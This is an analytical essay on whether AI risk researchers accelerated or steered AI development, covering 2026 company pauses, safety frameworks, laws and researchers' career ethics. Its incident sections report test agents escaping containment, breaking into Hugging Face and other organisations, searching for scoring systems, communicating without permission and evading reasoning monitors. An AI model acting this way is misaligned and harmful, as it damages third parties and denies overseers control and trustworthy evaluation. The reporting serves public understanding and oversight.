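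A better answer is that the developer can fix the problem on its own. In the small models, removing text about AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Keeping that text and adding good examples in the last 1 per cent of pretraining cut the rate to about 1 per cent, though it was 9 per cent after post-training. Adding good examples also lowered scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points on average. OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that good examples would work as well in a large model, but they also suggest that bad examples would do less harm there.

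The good examples also depended on the warnings. Tice and colleagues took their scenarios from writing about AI safety, and in many of the good documents an AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so somebody first had to think of that action. If risk researchers had kept quiet, developers would have known less about what to train against, and everybody else would have had less chance to object to what the developers were doing.

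The case for withholding some technical details is stronger. Tice and colleagues note that if a model had a full account of how developers monitor its reasoning, it might work out when they are watching. The researchers think developers may still need to filter such text. Writers can also ask websites to keep automated collectors away from it, though collectors may ignore the request.

Researchers studying self-fulfilling misalignment released about 11 billion tokens of invented documents for others to study, far more text than any essayist could write in a lifetime. About half of the documents show AIs behaving badly. If a company trained a model on that half by mistake, the researchers might help to cause the misalignment they study.

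### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and a research model that only its staff could use caused most of the trouble.

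OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and released a technical report on 26 August. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks) had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

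Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that staff had misconfigured the evaluations and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a related result in September, but its test took place entirely in a simulation. According to The Next Web, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

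### What caused the harm?

Under the but-for test, OpenAI's evaluation caused the break-in at Hugging Face, because without it the models would have had no reason to go there that week. OpenAI said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to a hacking benchmark. METR concluded in August that they seemed to be looking more for how the evaluation's scoring worked than for answers to steal. On either account, the models' goal came from the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

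But the test may also have revealed behaviour that would have appeared in ordinary use. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A customer who asks an agent to solve a hard problem also gives it a goal, and the agent might act the same way to reach it. The simulated attacks in the British test also support this possibility.

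OpenAI ran the July tests without the guardrails it uses on its public products. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that these guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, deployment would probably have caused less harm than the test did. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this. The guardrails also protect people only while OpenAI is running the model, so they would not help if somebody stole it.

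The best-supported explanation for the damage is careless containment. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. Afterwards the company planned stricter network controls, regular security tests and better monitoring, all precautions one would expect when asking a model to hack. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations were also a failure of containment, whereas the British researchers found dangerous behaviour without exposing a real target to a model.

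These explanations are compatible. On the NESS test, the Hugging Face break-in needed a model that would cross boundaries, a task that gave it a reason to, and an enclosure it could escape from, so all three were causes. But better containment would have prevented the harm while still letting OpenAI learn how its models behaved. The incidents are therefore a much stronger reason to blame the companies for how they ran the tests than to oppose testing.

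Training could explain the break-in without any influence from stories about rebellious machines, because rewarding a model for solving problems can also reward it for solving them in ways that nobody wanted. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. A model trained mainly to get high scores might have looked for the scoring system even if every writer had described only obedient AIs.

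### The comparison with virology

Virologists have had a similar argument about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to see whether it could become more contagious or more deadly. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The strongest defence of such work is that viruses mutate in the wild anyway, so it may be safer to learn in a secure laboratory which mutations to watch for, and to start preparing vaccines before an outbreak. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that one escape could start the pandemic the scientists hoped to prevent, and that safer methods could teach us much of the same. The United States paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017 under a new review process. AI testers can use part of the virologists'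 defence with more confidence, because they usually test a model that a company has already built for other reasons, whereas a virologist may create a virus that would never have existed. But dangerous AI models, unlike wild viruses, exist only because companies build them, and some of those companies also run the tests.

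## What risk researchers have managed to change

The claim that risk researchers steer AI would fail if they couldn't change how it turns out, even if they had done nothing to speed it up. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard with any new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

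Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught people little, which is the first half of the dilemma. His company, Anthropic, now faces the second half, because slowing down costs it far more than it would have when it was a start-up in 2023. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its market value reached $2 trillion that day and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

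Because Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, he advised people to keep their options open so that they could easily correct a mistake once they found it. Risk researchers similarly persuaded AI companies to decide in advance what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluators who later became METR worked out much of the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own.

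Safety frameworks are probably the clearest case of risk researchers changing what AI companies do. Customers weren't asking for them. Regulators might eventually have demanded some kind of risk plan, as they do from chemical plants, but they would have had little idea which AI abilities to test for.

Amodei describes how job candidates helped such practices spread. When a candidate chose Anthropic because of something responsible it did, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few candidates did so, the other companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". We have only his account of how often it worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want the job.

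Companies have kept their frameworks better than they have kept the promises in them. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, a promise that was easy to make in 2023, when no model came close to the limits. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company without a lead has the most to lose by pausing, so Anthropic dropped the pledge for the situation in which it would have mattered most.

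### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, the companies began to pause anyway.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached an outside chatbot |
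| OpenAI, autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Perhaps the incidents caused these pauses and the researchers had little to do with them. The timing supports this. Researchers had asked for years for AI development to slow down without getting a pause, but OpenAI stopped some of its training within about five weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presented the August pause as a response to a model's escape from its test environment.

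But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gave a second reason, separate from the break-in. It cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was worried because it had tested the model against a limit it had written down in advance, which is what the researchers had wanted companies to do.

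In September, an OpenAI model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog found a weakness in the network's filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). It didn't identify the person, and people outside OpenAI would probably have noticed nothing. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began to review it three minutes later. Without the monitoring, OpenAI might never have known about the incident. The response went less well, because an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours.

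The July break-in is better evidence for the rival explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so Hugging Face would have disclosed it even if OpenAI had employed no safety researchers.

Earlier safety research also supplied some of the remedies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning, and a safety review each model must pass before it moves from research to wider use. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power had long used safety cases, and AI safety researchers had been adapting them for about two years before the break-in. OpenAI has so far adopted the idea only in part. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes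 full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation.

Risk researchers had little to do with other remedies. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, which any competent security team would have suggested after such a break-in. But it then asked outsiders to check the result, and METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

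On the NESS test, the incidents and the earlier research were both causes of OpenAI's pauses. The but-for test is harder to apply. A company with no safety researchers would probably still have repaired its network after breaking into someone else's, but it seems much less likely that it would have stopped work on its best models for 11 days because one of them had talked to a chatbot.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by incidents alone. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard. But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, and the whole industry was nervous after July, so the incidents may have made the decision easier. Along with the delay, Anthropic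 has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Sceptics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October, in the document it filed before selling shares, describing such measures as a risk to its revenue. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement to investors could lead to legal action. But it objects that Anthropic kept its products on schedule, including two new models ten days before the listing, and alone decides when its security is good enough. The objection is fair, since under the old pledge outsiders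 could at least have compared the company's conduct with a written rule.

### How much time did the pauses gain?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues. Amodei says that smaller experiments continue during the delay and will make up for part of it.

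Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Lifland thinks this could do more, because the company would lose time with every new model rather than just once. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress, he expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

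These figures come from his own group's model of AI progress, and he says they are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, the voluntary measures have gained much less time than risk researchers may have lost. Cottier thought that OpenAI had brought GPT-3 forward by 5 to 17 months. The comparison is loose, since a month in 2020 may have mattered less than a week does now, but the two effects are equal only if recent time is valued very highly.

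OpenAI's pauses were short too. It resumed training on 1 October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the company's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is OpenAI's first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The pauses have ended, but the reviews and monitoring it introduced after July are still in place, and the company says they slow its releases.

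### Laws

A law should last longer than a company policy, because a company can't drop it when a rival gets ahead. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder bill, SB 53, the following year. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, and legislators in Illinois took up the same subject in SB 315.

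Risk researchers influenced the California and New York laws. Groups that worry about catastrophic risk campaigned for both, and the main requirement came from frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily. Supporters had to give up a good deal to get the laws passed, though. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

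The requirements that survived may also be easy to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy, which is the one it takes seriously. He likes the leading companies' risk reports because they often reveal embarrassing things, but he doesn't know how to write a rule that would stop a less willing company from producing a useless report.

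In Washington, risk researchers have changed very little. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. An audit does burden a small company more than a large one, but lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did by applying SB 53's main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That exemption leaves a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

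### Letters, essays and the White House accord

Public appeals have had the least measurable effect. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, but no company paused. That May, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Executives probably found it easier to sign because it contained no specific demands.

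The 2023 letters may still have helped indirectly. That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and set up the institute that now tests leading models. Ministers would probably have done something about AI after ChatGPT anyway, but they would have been much less likely to pay for tests of whether people could lose control of a model if nobody had been warning them about that risk.

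In July 2026, employees of the companies themselves made a more modest request. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and lack the means to do it together. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter doesn't mention the July break-in, which suggests that senior staff had other reasons for wanting a way to slow down.

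Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed to this. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the agreement came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the executives also had to explain the summer's break-ins.

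The most concrete result was that Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Both have let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says the access falls short of what they promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even so, outsiders can now check things they couldn't a year ago.

Amodei had also asked for cooperation with China in his essay, and within two weeks the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Governments usually spend more than two weeks preparing for a summit, so the essay probably had little influence on the announcement.

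On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his evaluators. Risk researchers had been asking for outside audits for years, so they can claim some credit for the content. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

By late November the appeals had become more drastic. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training stronger ones. Pachocki called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. They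 said that the September pause had put them at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they didn't know what standards their rivals were following. Altman had the same worry about rivals in 2015, but he now gives it as a reason to agree on limits.

### Has steering failed?

Yudkowsky and Soares would say none of this is nearly enough. They think nobody, however careful, knows how to make a superintelligence want what people want. In their view, a company that delays its next model by six weeks only postpones the same outcome.

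In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls the present approach to alignment a "failed paradigm". He uses "pessimization" for the way some people tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want, and argues that people with such a record shouldn't have great power, even if they mean well.

Lifland supports most of what Amodei proposes but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he concludes that the two countries will probably have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

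Others, such as Sam Marks and Asya Bergal, think things would probably be worse without the researchers' work. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record has justified its strategy, though he admits to many mistakes. They and Yudkowsky and Soares could all be right, because risk researchers may have made a disaster less likely but still left it very likely.

To find out whether risk researchers have made things better, evaluators could compare models that are about equally capable but come from companies that put very different amounts of effort into safety. They would give all the models the same tests, using situations that none had seen in training. If the models from the more careful companies deceived people or escaped containment much less often, that would be good evidence that the effort matters. If all the models behaved about equally well, the cause would more likely be something the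 companies share, such as training their models on human writing or having customers who dislike being lied to.

Whether the improvement is enough depends on whether control keeps up as models become more capable. Recent evidence favours the pessimists. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and it was better at evading some monitoring. If several generations of models became both more capable and easier to monitor, that would be evidence against the pessimists. It wouldn't settle the matter for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the fatal failure only when a system is powerful enough to defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test that prediction.

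It would also help to see a company give up a lead it could have kept. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If it does so while its rivals are releasing stronger models, he will have a much better answer to people who think Anthropic slows down only when doing so does it little harm.

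## What this means for how a safety researcher should act

A safety researcher with a job offer has to accept or decline it before anyone knows whether her field has done more good than harm. She will probably be one of thousands of causes that shape how AI turns out. Her share of the blame or credit depends on what she could foresee, what she intended, what else she could have done and what she gained.

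Researchers' ability to foresee how their work will be used has changed the most. When Paul Christiano and his co-authors published their work on human feedback in 2017, they had little reason to expect that it would help sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people. A researcher who finds a similar method today knows that it did. Sam Marks of Anthropic accepted this in the discussion under *What just happened?*. He wrote that if Christiano's way of choosing projects had made things worse, he ought to stop choosing his own that way, and he wouldn't argue that this time would be different. But he wasn't convinced that it had made things worse.

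Good intentions only partly excuse researchers who speed up AI. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in 2000, but few risk researchers have wanted that since, and most of those who sped AI up were trying to do something else. That is better than doing it on purpose, but anyone who expects a harmful side effect still needs a good reason to go ahead. Frontier companies compete for people who could easily find other work, so few of their staff can say they had no choice. Those who own shares have profited from the race whatever they intended. Ngo says the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice.

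### The replaceability argument

Many people justify working for an AI company by saying that somebody else would take the job if they didn't. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, gave the argument its best-known form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagined Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly worse doctor would save nine, so her taking it saves only one more life a week.

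The same reasoning makes harmful jobs look less harmful. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds little to the damage, because another engineer would have done the same work. She might even do less damage than that engineer would, and she can give away most of her salary. MacAskill concluded that a well-paid but morally controversial career is often better than a harmless one that pays less, although he ruled out working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

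The weak point is what happens to the other engineer. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) pointed out that the person who would have taken the job takes a different one, which displaces somebody else, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sophie's work at an AI company would make dangerous AI arrive ten hours sooner, and that her replacement's work there would make it arrive nine hours sooner. If the replacement would do no AI work elsewhere, Sophie's taking the job makes dangerous AI arrive one hour sooner. But the replacement may go to a rival that would otherwise have left a post empty. If the work there makes dangerous AI arrive eight hours sooner, Sophie's decision makes it arrive nine hours sooner in total.

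Todd and MacAskill founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which later played the argument down. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it warned that people who suit a job well are probably hard to replace, and that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis. If Geoffrey Irving had not moved to DeepMind, for example, somebody else would surely have taken a research post there, but probably not somebody who had seen OpenAI's unreleased models and could persuade DeepMind to build its own.

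Even a correct calculation may leave something out. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job making chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a far more zealous man. Under the replaceability argument, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because he would be spending his life on something he believed was wrong.

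MacAskill granted this in George's case but thought it seldom applied. Many people have no deep objection to the job, and others misjudge what their values require. If a campaigner hates oil companies because she cares about the climate, she might help it more by working for one and donating her pay. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he loathed to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

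A safety researcher can hardly claim to have no objection to dangerous AI, but she can say that she cares about people surviving it and that her job helps. Her integrity then depends on whether the job really does reduce the danger, which she has to judge with a large salary on offer. It also seems easy to be generous in such judgments. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with others.

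Two of MacAskill's own points should make her more cautious. He accepted that causing harm counts for more than producing an equal benefit, so he wouldn't bomb a munitions factory to save 101 civilians if the bombing killed 100 others. By that standard, safety work that speeds up AI needs to do considerably more good than harm. His most admired example, Oskar Schindler, ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, but he deliberately ran the factories badly. Safety researchers at AI companies, by contrast, mostly try to do their jobs well, and the ones critics blame most did brilliant work.

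### Joining a frontier company

The best reason to join is that some safety work is very hard to do from outside. Staff can study a model before release and change how the company trains it. Marks added that safety researchers who work on real products notice simple improvements that others miss and learn how to put new safeguards into practice quickly. Another participant in the discussion argued that the people who build AI should be people who fear it, because if everyone who fears it resigns, only people who don't will be left to build it.

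In an argument with Marks, Ngo compared AI companies to arms factories in the years before the First World War. He wrote that at most of the crucial points, somebody sits under a banner that says "SAFETY" and can explain fluently why their work makes war less likely. Marks thought this was a fair description of people who want to help one company beat another, but not necessarily of everyone else. He suggested that some safety researchers might be like medics, who wish the war would stop and meanwhile treat the wounded. Others might be like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army better at fighting. He thought the engineers were closer to the present situation in AI.

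Ngo liked the story about the engineers and extended it. In his version, a peace faction in 1905 talks so much about the horrors of modern weapons that several great powers set up departments to develop them. Some of the faction's leaders join those departments to work on targeting. Their weapons are so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars, and soon anyone who cares about peace goes into targeting by default. Ngo considers this faction dead because nobody can tell its sincere members from those who are making excuses or lying.

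Comparing safety researchers to medics is less reassuring than it seems, since an army doctor also sends soldiers back to the front. The comparison also misses that RLHF attracted new investors to AI, which an army doctor doesn't do for a war. Ngo's story fits the history better, though he built it to fit, and it leaves out a point that matters to Marks, that civilians are better off with accurate weapons if the war is coming whatever the engineers do. So the argument about joining again depends on the first premise, that the war is coming anyway. That premise is much stronger for one recruit in 2026 than for the people who started the companies.

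The job may also change the person who takes it. MacAskill mentioned this risk for idealists who go into finance, and Ngo gives himself as an example. While writing his essay, he reread an old post that criticised the movement for failing to challenge AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Marks leads a team at Anthropic, but he thinks it very unlikely that speeding up one's favourite AI company is the best way to improve the world. He prefers safety teams, independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and government testing institutes. He also doubts that worried employees should stay mainly to put pressure on their managers, because they will lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He suggests that anyone considering an offer talk it over with thoughtful people who don't work for an AI developer.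 On the evidence so far, taking a specific safety job is defensible, but taking a capabilities job in order to be a good influence is much harder to defend.

### Withholding results

A researcher who fears that her results will speed up AI can keep them to herself. MIRI tried this more thoroughly than anyone. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

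Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the problem. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error might be but makes nothing faster. If a theory of safe AI were like that, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this itself. A theory of safe AI might lead to more powerful AI in the same way, and Soares thought it might take years to find out which kind of theory it was.

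Secrecy was also supposed to help MIRI's researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares added that outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas anyway. Similarly, most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn Michael Faraday's notebooks of observations about electricity and magnetism into a few equations.

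Soares expected this secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors that its work deserved money. He also expected that outsiders who cared about the same problems would be unable to build on its results and might waste time rediscovering them. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, still welcomed the experiment because it would at least produce data on the effects of such secrecy.

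MIRI's period of secret research produced very little data. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the institute felt in December 2019 that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported Soares's verdict that the research had "largely failed". By 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. The work was ambitious and might have failed in public too, so its failure isn't much of an argument against secrecy. But outsiders couldn't point out mistakes during the work, and they still can't learn much from the failure. There may also have been nothing dangerous to hide if the research led nowhere.

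Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning, is a more useful test because it certainly worked. Ngo credits an independent researcher known as Janus with knowing about it for more than a year before it became popular and not publicising it widely. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to WebGPT said he had pressed EleutherAI to keep quiet about the technique. He now doubts that this made any difference and isn't sure he would do it again. Results like this are among the hardest to hold back because anyone can discover them by typing into a chatbot.

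For results that are harder to rediscover, a researcher has options between silence and publication. MIRI wanted to be able to share some findings only with other careful groups. One of Marks's favourite proposals would require AI companies to devote a lot of computing power to research they publish. These positions are compatible, because a method that mainly makes models easier to check should probably reach every developer, while one that mainly makes them more useful can be published later.

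### Leaving and speaking out

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they were afraid of damaging their careers.

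Rotblat's departure didn't noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested about seven months later. It didn't start a public argument either, since he had agreed to keep his reasons to himself. He became influential later, through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation is therefore a good example of integrity, but it doesn't show that resigning can stop a project.

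Daniel Kokotajlo had more immediate success. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought the shares were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After reporters exposed the agreements that May, OpenAI released former employees from them and let people keep their shares. In June he and 12 others published a letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks.

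One resignation from OpenAI changed a rule that had been keeping other people quiet. It didn't slow the company down, and OpenAI lost someone who worried about its conduct. Ngo complained that nobody had resigned publicly from Anthropic over its decision to advance the frontier. Soon after Ngo wrote this, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, and the September agreement on a slower pace came later.

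Not everyone should join a company in order to leave it. Ngo thinks that he and Kokotajlo learned from OpenAI how to deal with people who mislead them, but that most of the alignment researchers there got worse at this. Another participant compared joining to working for an evil empire, where somebody occasionally leaks the invasion plans but far more often people end up helping the empire. He also thought it was usually wrong to join with the intention of sabotage, because then nobody can trust anybody.

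### Campaigning for a halt

Someone campaigning for a halt to AI development doesn't need to worry about replaceability, because if the halt binds every company, nobody can take over the work. Groups such as PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, want governments to agree to a halt by treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton signed it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a binding halt is the option that best matches the danger.

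The obvious objection is that no government has agreed to a halt. Carl Shulman, an early researcher on AI risk, also thinks the world may have only a limited willingness to pause, and that a pause will do much more good later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. A voluntary pause now might use up that willingness. Ngo is sceptical of this, and political support doesn't always run out with use, since people who have rehearsed a pause may find the next one easier.

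Ngo admires the campaigners' courage but doubts that they think clearly enough about politics. Some ways of stopping AI would give a few officials enormous power over it, and he fears that the movement can't reliably tell which ones would. A government that can shut down every large data centre could also keep control of the only one still running. Campaigners can partly address this risk by demanding outside inspection of governments as well as companies.

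One reader of Ngo's essay wanted to pair the ban with an attractive alternative. He noted that opponents of nuclear power had helped steer researchers and investors towards renewable energy, and suggested that opponents of AI could promote technologies that improve people instead of replacing them, such as gene therapy or brain-computer interfaces. The comparison is awkward because coal and gas often replaced nuclear power, but his proposal does give ambitious engineers something else to work on.

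### Ngo's norms

Ngo doesn't trust himself or almost anyone else in the field to calculate whether a particular job or project will do good on balance. He compares people who rely on such calculations to a fund manager who agrees that the market is a bubble, but promises to invest while it rises and sell before it bursts. Each person who does this makes the bubble bigger. In *What just happened?* he proposes three norms that depend less on getting these calculations right.

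He asks people to choose as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them or independently reach the same decision by the same reasoning. He also thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. Under this norm, the three cautious laboratories that each joined the race because they expected the other two to join would have stayed out.

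The norm leaves open which choice people should imagine everybody making. Ngo expects it to stop people from joining reckless companies in the hope of limiting the damage. But the participant who wanted frightened people to build AI had reached the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning, imagining what the companies would be like if all the frightened people left. Another reader pointed this out and doubted that the norm was what divided Ngo from his opponents. He seems to be right, since Ngo and his opponents disagree about what the companies would do without those people, and no principle about choosing for others can settle that.

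Ngo's next norm is more useful. He wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions rest on, and to admit when events prove those beliefs wrong or their reasons change. If Amodei had publicly promised that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, his staff would have known what to object to when it began to do so. Rotblat had a reason of this kind, even if he didn't announce it beforehand, and he left when it no longer applied. A researcher joining a company today might write down that she will leave if her team's safety methods are still secret after two years, or if the company releases a model over the objections of its outside evaluators. MacAskill recommended a similar public declaration to idealists who feared that finance would corrupt them, because going back on it would embarrass them.

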